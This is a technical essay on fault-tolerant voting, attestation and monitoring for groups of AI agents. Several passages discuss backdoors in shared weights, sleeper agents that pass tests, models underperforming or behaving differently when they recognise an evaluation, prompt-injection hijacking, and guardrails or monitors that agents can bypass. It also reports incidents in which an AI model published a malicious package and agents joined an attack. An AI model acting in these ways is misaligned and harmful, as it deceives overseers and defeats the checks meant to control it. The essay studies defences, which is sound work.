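A and B cannot tell which situation they are in, so any choice may break the rule. The same happens in any group of 3f members, because it must be able to decide after hearing from 2f of them, and their votes may split f to f. With 3f+1 members, the group can wait for 2f+1 votes. One supplier then has at least f+1 votes, at least one of them from a correct member.

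Nobody equivocated in this example, and every vote could have carried a valid signature. Ben-David and Nayak note that the limit holds even if members can only crash. The definition counts a member as faulty if it crashes at any time, so even a vote it cast honestly before crashing does not count as a correct input, though in practice nobody would mind using it. The crash-only case matters because a trusted counter can at best make a Byzantine member behave like one that crashes, so the limit stays at 3f+1.

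The stricter rule requires more agents when there are more options. With three suppliers and two faulty agents, six votes could split evenly, leaving no supplier with three. The group then needs seven votes even if two agents stay silent, so it must have nine agents. The same counting gives (m+1)f+1 agents for m options and f faulty agents. The common-value rule requires 3f+1 agents for any number of options, because it allows any outcome when correct agents disagree.

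Different hardware does not remove the limit. Ben-David and Nayak compare trusted counters with shared memory, in which each member has a region that only it can write to and everyone can read. If two correct members each write a message and then read the other's region, the second to write is sure to see the first one's message. Counters do not guarantee this when f is greater than 1, because messages in both directions may be late. *The Impact of RDMA on Agreement* (2019) uses this kind of shared memory to reach weak agreement with 2f+1 members. But none of the shared-memory designs that Ben-David and Nayak survey can achieve strong agreement with 3f members or fewer.

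A known time limit on message delivery does help. If every message from a correct member arrives within an hour, for example, the group can wait an hour and be sure it has every correct member's vote. Strong agreement then needs only n > 2f, with signatures but no trusted counters. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) gives a short proof that 2f members are not enough. With 2f members, half could propose 0 and the other half 1. Either half may be the faulty one, and no outcome is acceptable in both cases.

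Ben-David and Nayak object that a safe time limit may have to be very long, which makes the protocol slow. That is a serious drawback for a database. Agents choosing a supplier can probably wait an hour, but the guarantee fails if an attacker can delay a correct agent's messages for longer than that.

### Five agents choosing a supplier

Suppose a company has five purchasing agents, A to E. One supplier, Acme, publishes its price of $100 a unit. Another, Birch, charges $90 but gives its price only on request, so each agent asks for a quote and reports it to the group. D and E are faulty and report $130. All five agents have trusted counters and sign their messages, and D and E tell everyone the same thing. With two faulty agents (f = 2), a group of five has 2f+1 members, which is enough to agree on the order of messages.

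If the group uses the counters only to agree on one report, it may agree on a false one. D proposes its own report, and A, D and E confirm receiving it, which makes a quorum of three. A has checked D's signature and number but not the price. All five agents then record $130, and the company pays Acme $10 a unit more than it had to. The protocol has met weak validity, and no two members have received different messages.

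The company could instead take the median of all five reports. The reports are 90, 90, 90, 130 and 130, so the median is 90 and the group chooses Birch. But D and E can block the decision by sending nothing. To avoid this, the group could continue with any three reports, but A's and B's may arrive late. The median of the other three, 90, 130 and 130, is 130.

Waiting for three identical reports avoids both problems as long as the price is stable. D and E can produce only two copies of a false price, and the three correct agents will eventually produce three copies of the true one. Five agents are enough for this on any network that eventually delivers messages, even without counters. But if Birch changes its quote during the day, A, B and C may honestly report 90, 92 and 94. No three reports match, and the group has to wait forever or fall back on another rule. The limit of 3f+1 applies to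 groups that must reach a decision even when their correct members disagree.

With seven agents, two of them faulty, the group can continue after receiving five reports. At most two of the five are false, so the median lies within the range of the honest quotes. If the honest quotes run from 90 to 95, false reports can raise the median to 95 at most, which is still below Acme's price. The agents also have to agree on which five reports to use, and they can do so even without counters because seven is 3f+1 for f = 2.

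The company could also ask Birch to sign its quotes. The members would then reject any report without a signed quote, so D could no longer invent a price. The group would again be choosing among genuine inputs, and five members with counters would be enough. Signing does not help with a question such as whether Birch will deliver on time, because nobody can sign the right answer in advance.

### Thresholds by task

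The table compares groups on a network without a known time limit. "With both" means that members cannot equivocate and have transferable signatures.

| Task | Ordinary Byzantine members | With both | What sets the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering messages | 3f+1 | 2f+1 | Two quorums must not back different orders |
| Agreeing on a reported value when honest reports may differ | 3f+1 | 3f+1 | The outcome must not rest on faulty members alone |
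| Majority vote on a fact that every correct member gets right | 2f+1 | 2f+1 | Correct votes must outnumber false ones |
| Preventing a harmful act by one agent that can act alone | No number is enough | No number is enough | The act needs nobody's vote |

The second row uses the common-value rule, and a known time limit lowers the number of members needed to 2f+1 if they have signatures. In the third row, someone counts the votes and accepts an answer once f+1 members have given it. A faulty member gains nothing by telling different people different things, because f false votes are never enough. Preventing equivocation therefore doesn't reduce the number of members needed, though the group may still want it to keep one common record of the vote.

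The third row also assumes that every correct member has the right answer. A sound model can miss a flaw in software, and a vote counter cannot distinguish that mistake from a lie. When members vote on a fact, f must therefore include both the members that are mistaken and those that lie.

In the last row, the agent can act without its peers. After Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during Anthropic's tests, a vote by other agents would not have undone the effects. A group can prevent such an act only if the agent needs the group's approval first. For example, if releasing a payment takes signatures from f+1 members, the faulty members cannot release it alone. Requiring approval turns the decision into a vote, so the thresholds in the rows above apply.

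### When every member runs the same weights

All these thresholds assume that no more than f members are faulty. Castro and Liskov advised running a different implementation on each machine so that failures would be independent. Attestation can lead a group to do the opposite, because the easiest policy to administer is to approve a single hash, which makes every member run the same model.

Asking one model several times adds little. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had language models vote five times on behalf of each voter. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and Llama did so for 84 to 90%. The errors for the worst-represented groups were statistically indistinguishable between one run and five.

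Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the effect on tasks that resemble software review. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which approved or rejected items with known answers. In one of the four tasks, the models judged 357 short programs, 157 of which contained a planted error that made them fail their official tests.

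Li and Hai model how errors coincide by giving each agent a hidden score with two parts, one common to all the agents and one of its own. The correlation ρ between two agents' scores is the share of the variance that comes from the common part. When ρ is 0 the agents err independently, and when it is 1 they always err together. For repeated runs of the same model, the median ρ was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking the majority of three runs hardly reduced the losses from wrong decisions. For open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6.

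If ρ is above zero, adding voters reduces the error of a majority vote only down to a floor. For agents that are each right with probability p > ½, Li and Hai give the floor as

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An agent that is right 80% of the time has Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84. With ρ = 0.6, the floor is Φ(−0.84/0.775) ≈ 0.14. A very large committee of such agents would still be wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent. With ρ = 1, the committee does no better than a single member. The formula assumes that all agents are equally accurate and equally correlated, which no real group satisfies exactly.

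### Different models, similar mistakes

A group could accept several hashes and require each member to show a different one. Attestation would then enforce diversity, but models with different weights often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

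Models with different hashes may also be closely related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation φ, they carry as much information as

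k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families, and on the main dataset φ was 0.391. The panel was therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes, and at that correlation no panel of any size could exceed 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

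Kohli treats the majority answer of 100 people as correct, and the questions are about whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. Li and Hai's programs leave less room for that, since a program either fails its tests or passes them. (Their ρ describes hidden scores and usually comes out higher than φ would for the same votes, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

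Models also make correlated errors in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier work cited in the paper.

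Several of these studies used models that were no longer the strongest by late 2026. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more mistakes, so there is little reason to expect newer models to be more independent. The studies also measured mistakes rather than deception, so they do not show how often two misaligned models would lie about the same thing. The closest evidence is OpenAI's July incident, in which most of the agents on the message board joined the attack.

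A group can recover some of the loss by changing the number of approvals it requires. Li and Hai set each committee's threshold according to how serious a wrong approval is compared with a wrong rejection. This reduced their measure of loss from 60.3 under majority voting to 52.5. Also accounting for the correlations lowered it only slightly further, to 50.8.

A missed flaw in the payment software does more harm than a delayed change, so the company might require all three reviewing agents to report "safe" instead of just two. If each agent independently misses 20% of flaws, this reduces the share that gets through from 10.4% to 0.8%. If they all miss the same flaws, the share is 20% under either rule. Requiring unanimity also lets one faulty agent block every change by reporting "unsafe" or not reporting at all.

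### Seven agents with a common cause of failure

A group of seven agents can tolerate two faults under the 3f+1 rule and three under the 2f+1 rule. To illustrate how much the extra tolerance helps, suppose each agent is faulty with probability 5%. This figure and the share of common faults used below are both invented.

If faults are independent, the probability of exactly i faulty agents is

C(7, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(7−i),

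where C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i agents from seven. This gives 0.698337 for no faults, 0.257282 for one, 0.040623 for two and 0.003563 for three. The chance of more than two is 1 minus the first three figures, or 0.003757, which is about 0.38%. Subtracting the figure for exactly three leaves 0.000194, or about 0.019%, for more than three. Raising f from 2 to 3 makes failure about 19 times less likely.

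Now suppose a tenth of each agent's fault probability comes from a cause common to all seven, such as a backdoor in their shared weights that is triggered by text in a document they all read.

1. The common cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and makes all seven agents faulty.
2. Otherwise, each agent fails independently with probability q. To keep each agent's total at 5%, q must satisfy 0.005 + 0.995q = 0.05, so q ≈ 0.0452.
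3. With this q, the chance of more than two independent faults is 0.00282, and the chance of more than three is 0.00013.
4. The total chance of more than two faults is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.00282 ≈ 0.0078. For more than three, it is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.00013 ≈ 0.0051.

| Share of each agent's fault probability that is common | More than 2 faulty | More than 3 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38% | 0.019% |
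| One tenth | 0.78% | 0.51% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

If one tenth of faults are shared, the extra tolerance cuts the risk by only about a third. Adding more agents with the same weights cannot bring the risk below 0.5%, because the shared faults affect them too. If all faults are shared, seven agents fail as often as one.

Attestation mainly reduces independent faults. It prevents much of the tampering by different operators, who are likely to act independently unless they collude, but it does not remove common faults such as a flaw in the approved weights. Suppose attestation reduces the chance of an independent fault from 4.5% to 1% and leaves the chance of a common fault at 0.5%. The chance of more than two faults falls from 0.78% to about 0.50%, and the chance of more than three is also about 0.50%. Further protection against the hosts, or raising f from 2 to 3, would then gain almost nothing.

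## Can an agent's behaviour be attested?

A flaw in the approved weights makes every member that runs them faulty, and a hash of the weights does not reveal the flaw. A group would learn more from a report on how its members behave. Researchers have worked on such reports since at least 2004. Recent systems for language models and agents attest a test result, the use of a filter, or a record of the agent's actions.

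### From hashes to properties

Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, criticised existing attestation methods as static and inexpressive. A hash identifies a program as it loads but does not describe what the program does. Their alternative uses a language-based virtual machine, software (like Java's) that executes another program's instructions and can therefore examine them. It could attest high-level properties of the program, including ones that change as it runs. Haldar and colleagues built a prototype and tried it on a peer-to-peer network protocol and a distributed computing application. Bechtold (2005), in a post of the same name, explained the motive for this approach, which is that attestation should establish whether a program behaves maliciously rather than which program it is.

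The method is hard to apply to AI agents. A language model performs the same kinds of additions and multiplications whatever it is writing, so examining them one by one reveals little about how the model will behave.

Trusted hardware can certify only that a program turned an input into an output. To attest behaviour, designers therefore add a second program that examines the first, such as a test, and have the hardware certify the second program's output.

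### Signing a test result

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to machine learning. Developers publish test scores in model cards, and readers have to trust those scores. Hugging Face offers to compute and sign some scores itself, but the developer has to hand over the model. With Laminator, the developer runs the test in an enclave on its own machine. The enclave computes outputs o from inputs i with a known procedure f, and signs a statement about i and o only if the property in question holds. For an accuracy score, i is the model and the test set, and o is the score.

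Duddu and colleagues also proposed an inference card, which links a single answer to the model and the input that produced it. Their system, Laminator, used Intel's SGX enclaves and handled classifiers, not large language models. A verifier also needs someone to vouch for facts the hardware cannot compute, such as where a dataset came from.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extended signed tests to language models and to parties who distrust each other. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor its test questions, because a developer who knew the questions could prepare the model for them.

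1. An enclave starts from a published program, generates a key pair, and attests the program and the public key together.
2. The developer and the auditor check this report. The developer then encrypts the weights for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that hostile code in either upload cannot interfere with the measurements. It outputs a single overall result, R.
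4. The enclave signs a statement that links the hash of the weights and the hash of the test to R, and publishes it in a public log. (The paper's pseudocode omits R from the signed data. A real implementation would have to include it, or somebody could substitute a better score.)
5. When a user later sends a prompt, a new enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the log. The user receives the reply with a signature that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and R.

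If the hardware works, a verifier can conclude that the model with a given hash scored R on the test with a given hash, and that the same model wrote a given reply. This is an improvement over testing a model through an API, where the provider could use different weights for the test and for users.

An exception arises when an enclave is too small for the full model. The developer can then have an enclave produce a quantized (rounded) copy and sign a statement that the copy came from the original. The auditor tests the copy, and the developer deploys the original. Schnabl and colleagues regard the test of the copy as a valid approximation, but their results give some reason for caution. On 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 fields, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B in the enclave got 51.4% right. The 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU got 58.9%, though its context size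 was also different. The verifier may therefore believe only that a quantized copy of the deployed model scored R.

The two versions did about equally well on toxicity. The copy gave toxic replies to 12 of 500 test messages (2.4%), and the larger version to 2.6%. Given that sample size, the copy's true rate on such messages could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.1%.

The prototype was slow because its enclave, on Amazon's cloud, had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, against 202 on a GPU. In Schnabl and colleagues' price table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, about 48 times as much. They state the ratio as 21.7, but that matches their figures for a processor without an enclave. They expected GPUs with enclave support to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

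### Signing tests and answers on a GPU

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built with an Intel confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. When the system tests a model, the hardware signs the name of the operation, a challenge from the requester, the GPU's own attestation report, and hashes of the model, its tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the test set and the score.

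Large datasets often stay on disk, where the host could replace hard questions with easy ones after the enclave has hashed the file. The system therefore hashes each record at the moment it reads it. Because programs often read records in random order, it combines the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order:

H = ∏ h(dᵢ, i),

where dᵢ is the record with index i, h is a hash function whose values are elements of a large finite field, and the product runs over all the records read. Including the index i prevents the host from returning one record when the program has asked for another.

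The table shows the overhead the measurements added for Llama-3.1-8B. Both columns are for runs inside an enclave, so the difference between them excludes the enclave's own overhead.

| Task | With attestation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU test, questions in memory | 7.93 minutes | 7.73 minutes |
| MMLU test, questions on disk | 8.78 minutes | 7.80 minutes |
| Single-answer test | 43.3 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
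| Session of 50 prompts | 256 seconds | 227 seconds |

The single-answer test took three times as long because the system spent about 27 seconds hashing, presumably mostly on the 15 GB of weights. In a session, the system needs to hash the weights only once, so the extra time is spread over all the answers.

For a session, the signed data also include a hash of the whole conversation. A verifier may then believe that the model with this hash produced this reply, given this conversation. Suppose that A, one of the three agents that review payment software, reports "safe" with such a signature. B and C can use the signature to confirm which text A had read and that A's model wrote the verdict, but not to check whether the verdict is right.

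Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with a formal verification tool. Like Omega's, their proof excludes physical attacks on the hardware.

### Proving that a filter ran

A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or replies against safety rules while the agent works, unlike a test, which takes place before it starts. Users of another company's agent cannot normally see whether its guardrail is on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the developer to prove that the guardrail is on while keeping the agent private.

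1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and starts both in an enclave. The hardware measures them.
2. The developer loads its own agent into the wrapper. The measurement does not cover the agent.
3. A user sends a request x. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail and returns a reply r.
4. The hardware signs the measurement together with a hash of x and r.
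5. The user computes the expected measurement from the public source code, compares the two, and checks the hash and the signature.

The verifier may then believe: "The guardrail program with this measurement ran when the agent produced this reply to this request."

Jin and colleagues tested the system on agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed report in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should with any correct use of hashes and signatures. Generating replies and running the guardrails took 25 to 38% longer inside an enclave than outside one, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost only 19 cents an hour, but that was 18.5 times as much as running without an enclave, mainly because the enclave needs more memory.

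The proof covered no model weights. The agent called GPT-5.1 through an outside API, and one of the two guardrails called its classifier, Llama Guard 3, through an API as well. The attested program specified which service to call and what to do with the answer. A user who relied on this guardrail therefore also relied on a remote company to run the genuine classifier.

The classifier itself was not very accurate. On a set of real user conversations, it caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of what it flagged was unsafe, giving an F1 score of 0.56 (1 is perfect). The second guardrail, which checked factual claims by searching the web, caught 81% of the false ones.

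Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising the proof as "proof of safety". Since the guardrail is open source, a malicious developer can study it and find harmful replies it lets through. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might also bypass the wrapper. They suggest restricting the unmeasured part to prompts and other text the machine cannot execute.

Their demonstration on the messaging service Telegram proves somewhat less than the full protocol. In the demonstration, the agent itself requests the signature, and the signed data don't include the user's request, so a signed "yes" could have been the answer to a different question.

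In the review group, a guardrail might catch malicious instructions that A attaches to its report. To catch a false "safe", it would have to review the software change itself. The group would then depend on the guardrail's judgement and would again need evidence that this judgement is good.

### Checking actions against rules

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system that attests what an agent does on its machine. It is for computing clusters that many research groups share, and it looks for agents that an attacker has hijacked through text in a data file or a tool's output. Such an agent has valid credentials, so ordinary access controls do not stop it.

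1. Each agent gets a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use, and how much data it may send. The user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job.
2. A monitor in each machine's operating system kernel records when the agent opens files, connects to the network or starts programs.
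3. Every second, a collector signs a bundle of these records and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It also looks for links between agents, such as one agent reading a file that another has just written.
5. If it finds a violation, AEGIS slows the agent down, cuts off its file access, suspends it or shuts it down, depending on the severity.

The verifier may believe that the machine's monitor recorded no action outside the agent's profile during the interval. For the review group, this could confirm that A opened the proposed change and contacted only its peers.

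Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack three times each, and AEGIS detected all twelve. In one kind, one agent left sensitive data in a shared folder and another sent it out, so each agent looked harmless by itself. Three simpler defences, including strict sandboxing, each detected two of the four attacks when tested on recorded traces. A tool that analysed each agent separately detected none.

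AEGIS needed the right check to catch each attack. In a simulated version of the tests, removing any one of four specialised checks let one attack through. One of these checks, a list of known injection phrases, is off by default, and without it AEGIS caught three of the four attacks. The researchers designed all four attacks, so the tests do not show how AEGIS would perform against an attacker who has studied its rules. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but even if these are representative, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%.

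AEGIS usually took half a second to detect an attack, by which time the agent had sent between 50 and 519 bytes. That is a tiny part of a scientific dataset but enough to contain a password. A payment can also go through in less than half a second. Checking more often reduces the delay, but AEGIS is designed to detect a violation after it has begun.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile, because an agent can do anything the profile doesn't forbid. AEGIS can count the bytes an agent sends to a permitted model provider, but it cannot read the encrypted content, so an agent might leak data slowly while staying within its byte allowance.

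The design also assumes that the kernel and the collector on each machine can be trusted. This is reasonable for a cluster under one administrator, but in a Byzantine group a faulty member's operator may control both and sign a clean record of actions that never took place. An enclave that holds a whole operating system, as Omega's does, could in principle also contain the monitor and the collector, so that attestation could cover them.

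Even an honest monitor would not catch a false verdict. The profile has to allow the agent to send "safe" to B and C, and the system calls look the same whether the verdict is true or false. AEGIS works where a rule can define a violation without judging a message's content.

### Random tests and chosen inputs

Of the three kinds of evidence, a test result comes closest to showing whether A's judgement is good. Suppose A finds every flaw in an attested test of 500 software changes, each containing a planted flaw. An agent that missed 0.6% of such flaws would find all 500 only about one time in twenty, since 0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The group can therefore be 95% confident that A misses fewer than 0.6% of flaws like those in the test.

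This applies only if later changes resemble those in the test. An attacker who finds one kind of flaw that A overlooks can put it into every change, and A will miss them all. A backdoor is an extreme case. If its trigger appears in one random change in a million, 500 random tests have a 99.95% chance of missing it, but the attacker can include it at will.

The result also depends on the prompt and tools used in the test. Schnabl and colleagues report 58.9% on MMLU, compared with a published score of 66.7% for Llama. They attribute the difference to the prompt, which contained five worked examples in the published test and none in theirs. In their toxicity test, the model had no tools and was told little more than that it was a helpful assistant. A could behave quite differently with long instructions, a memory and access to a code repository.

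A group can narrow this gap by testing the whole agent. The test would cover A's program, fixed instructions and tools, and the group would accept A's votes only while A runs that configuration. Each update would need a new test. The text A reads during a task would still vary, and it can carry prompt injections.

### Tests that a model recognises

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Schnabl and colleagues list deliberate underperformance by models in evaluations among the problems with current audits, citing 2025 work by van der Weij and colleagues. A model that hides dangerous behaviour during a safety test would also make the audit's results misleading. Attestation prevents the provider from treating test questions differently, but it cannot prevent the model from doing so, because the model has the same hash during the test and afterwards.

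Keeping the questions secret helps prevent a developer from training on them, but the model still receives them during the test, and their format may distinguish the test from ordinary use. The MMLU prompt that Schnabl and colleagues used ended with an instruction in capital letters to answer only A, B, C or D, which few users would write.

The incidents of 2026 show that a model's belief about its situation can affect what it does. Claude Mythos 5 did harm in Anthropic's tests because it believed it was in a simulation, so a test could overstate the danger. A test could also understate the danger, because a sleeper agent would pass it.

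The company in the example could reduce this problem by planting flaws among the normal changes. A would sign its verdicts as usual, and the company would later score the verdicts on the changes with planted flaws. If the planted flaws look like ordinary mistakes, A has no good way to tell which changes are tests. The score would still cover only the kinds of flaw that the company thought to plant.

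### When a bounded failure rate is enough

No number of tests can show that an agent never gives a false verdict. Even to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million cases, a company would need about three million tests without a failure. But a looser limit on each agent's failure rate may be enough if each failure does little harm and the agents fail independently.

Suppose 100 of the changes submitted each year contain a flaw, each of the three agents misses 1% of flaws, and a change goes live if two agents report "safe". If the agents err independently, a flaw gets through with probability

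3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 flaws a year. If they always miss the same flaws, one gets through each year. The table gives the expected yearly loss for two sizes of harm (all the figures are invented).

| Harm from each missed flaw | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $6 | $200 |
| $5 million | $150,000 | $5 million |

When a missed flaw costs $200, the company can accept either result, and an attested test that supports the 1% figure is useful evidence. When it costs $5 million, much depends on whether the errors are independent, which the company can't tell from separate scores for A, B and C. It would have to give all three the same test and compare which flaws each one missed. As the calculation for seven agents with shared weights showed, even a small share of common faults can account for most of the remaining risk.

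This reasoning covers only mistakes on ordinary changes. If an attacker chooses the changes, or if A is misaligned and waits for a flaw worth hiding, the 1% measured in the test no longer describes how often A will fail. The group must still count such a member towards f.

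## Which part of an agent can be a trusted component?

Tests can bound how often an agent fails on ordinary inputs, but they cannot show that it fails only by crashing, which is what a group assumes of a trusted component. A designer can still make that assumption about one part of the agent, a small attested program between the model and the other members. This program signs messages, counts votes and checks permissions. The group trusts only this program and treats the model, its prompt and its memory as Byzantine.

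### Why designers keep trusted parts small

The group relies on everything inside a trusted part being correct, so each addition is one more thing that could be wrong. Aguilera and colleagues point out that in a replicated service built only for crashes, the trusted part is in effect the whole data centre. Their system, uBFT, avoids even enclaves that run arbitrary programs. It prevents equivocation with the kind of shared memory described earlier, in which each region has only one writer, and it trusts only the few servers that hold this memory. These servers only read, write and check access rights, and need less than 1 MiB of memory whatever the application.

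Even a small program can have bugs. Messadi, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *SplitBFT*, warn that in designs with a trusted counter, one successful attack on a counter can break agreement for the whole group. They therefore assume that enclaves can be Byzantine too, and divide each member of a PBFT group into three:

- The Preparation enclave receives clients' requests and proposes or backs an order for them.
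- The Confirmation enclave checks that a quorum has backed the same order.
- The Execution enclave waits for a quorum of confirmations, then executes the request and replies to the client.

The Confirmation and Execution enclaves act only on a quorum of matching messages, so a single faulty sender cannot mislead them. A group of four machines (f = 1) stays consistent even if the Preparation enclave on one machine, the Confirmation enclave on another and the Execution enclave on a third are all faulty, whereas ordinary PBFT guarantees nothing with three faulty machines. Malicious hosts on all four machines cannot break consistency either, because they handle only networking, timers and similar tasks. They can stop the service, though, so it keeps running only if no more than f machines are faulty.

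SplitBFT still needs 3f+1 machines. Its guarantee fails if more than f enclaves of the same type are faulty, so a bug common to all copies of one type would defeat it. Messadi and colleagues suggest writing the copies in different programming languages. A bug could also affect all three types, because they share data definitions. These make up more than four fifths of each enclave's roughly 3,000 lines of code, not counting libraries. A trusted counter written in the same language as the enclaves took 439 lines.

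SplitBFT divides a member at the points where the next step needs a quorum. A group of agents has a similar point between one model's proposal and a decision that needs several models. Everything after that point could run as ordinary code. The alternative, which several research groups have tested, is to let the models reach agreement by talking to each other.

### Models that try to agree by themselves

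Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of agents a task that a short conventional program could solve. Each agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50 and has no stake in which number the group chooses. In every round, it sends the same number and justification to all the others, reads their messages and votes on whether to stop. A run succeeds if two thirds of the agents vote to stop within 50 rounds and all the honest agents hold the same number at that point, provided an honest agent started with that number.

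The agents used two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 and 16. With no Byzantine agent present, 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. A warning in the prompt that Byzantine agents might be present lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

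Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running the larger model. Success collapsed even with a single Byzantine agent, mostly because the groups ran out of time; they rarely settled on a wrong outcome. The success rule is the stricter form of strong validity, which no protocol could guarantee for nine agents and 51 possible numbers, but that does not explain why the groups failed to finish. The Byzantine agents could not equivocate, forge identities or suppress messages, so the groups failed to agree even though they already had the protection that a trusted counter gives.

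Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents using Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. Some Byzantine agents pushed the numbers up and others pushed them down. A trial succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number at the end, whatever that number was. With 15 honest agents, the group satisfies n ≥ 3f+1 for up to seven Byzantine ones, so a protocol that reaches agreement exists. The agents often failed well within this limit. In one set of experiments, with ten trials per setting, they agreed in 70% of trials with no Byzantine agents, 10% with two and 30% with four. Extending the game from 10 rounds to 30 did not reliably help.

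This is consistent with the theory. The limit means that some rule for updating the numbers will work, but a model told only to move towards the others' numbers may not follow one.

### Discarding extreme values

Anand and Pappas then put a classical filter in front of each model. The filter is ordinary code that sorts the values an agent has received,

v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ vₙ,

and discards the f lowest and the f highest. The model sees only the rest.

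Suppose seven agents report values and two are faulty. The honest values are 20, 22, 23, 25 and 26, and the faulty agents report 0 and 50. The filter removes the two lowest values, 0 and 20, and the two highest, 26 and 50, leaving 22, 23 and 25. If both faulty agents report 50, it leaves 23, 25 and 26. If they both report 24, their values survive, but honest agents could have settled on 24 anyway.

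The surviving values always lie within the range of the honest ones. If a survivor were higher than every honest value, then it and the f values the filter removed above it would all have come from faulty agents. That would make f+1 faulty agents, one more than the group has. The same argument rules out a survivor lower than every honest value.

With the filter, the agents agreed in all ten trials with two Byzantine agents and in every trial with four. An agent rarely knows exactly how many of its peers are Byzantine, so Anand and Pappas also set the filter to remove six values from each end when there were zero, two or four Byzantine agents. The agents again agreed in every trial. Without the filter, they agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of trials, respectively.

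The filter kept working even when the number of Byzantine agents exceeded the theoretical limit, probably because the attack was easy to filter. The Byzantine agents did not know about the filter and proposed extreme values, which it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary proposing values inside the honest range could evade it.

### Why the update should also be code

In this design, the model still chooses its next number after reading the filtered list, and nothing forces it to stay within the range of that list. The classical proofs need it to. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested whether language models behave this way, using eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model held an estimate x of how likely a claim was to be true, saw a peer's estimate y, and gave a revised estimate x′. The weight it put on the peer's view is

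λ = (x′ − x) / (y − x).

A λ of 0 means that the model ignored its peer, and a λ of 1 means that it adopted the peer's estimate. Averaging gives a value between 0 and 1. Over 73,080 exchanges, λ was regularly outside this range, and some values were negative, meaning that the model had moved away from its peer. If each agent can overshoot the range of opinions it sees by δ, the gap between the highest and lowest opinion in the group can grow by up to 2δ in a round, whereas averaging never lets it grow.

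Dhayalkar also simulated populations of 10,000 agents that followed the measured behaviour. With four of the eight models, the population became confident of false claims regardless of how the agents were connected. The models were small and the populations were simulated, so the result may not carry over to stronger agents. A designer can easily avoid the problem by computing the next value in code, for example as the median of the values that survive the filter. If the members have also agreed on one list of reports, they all compute the same median and need no further rounds.

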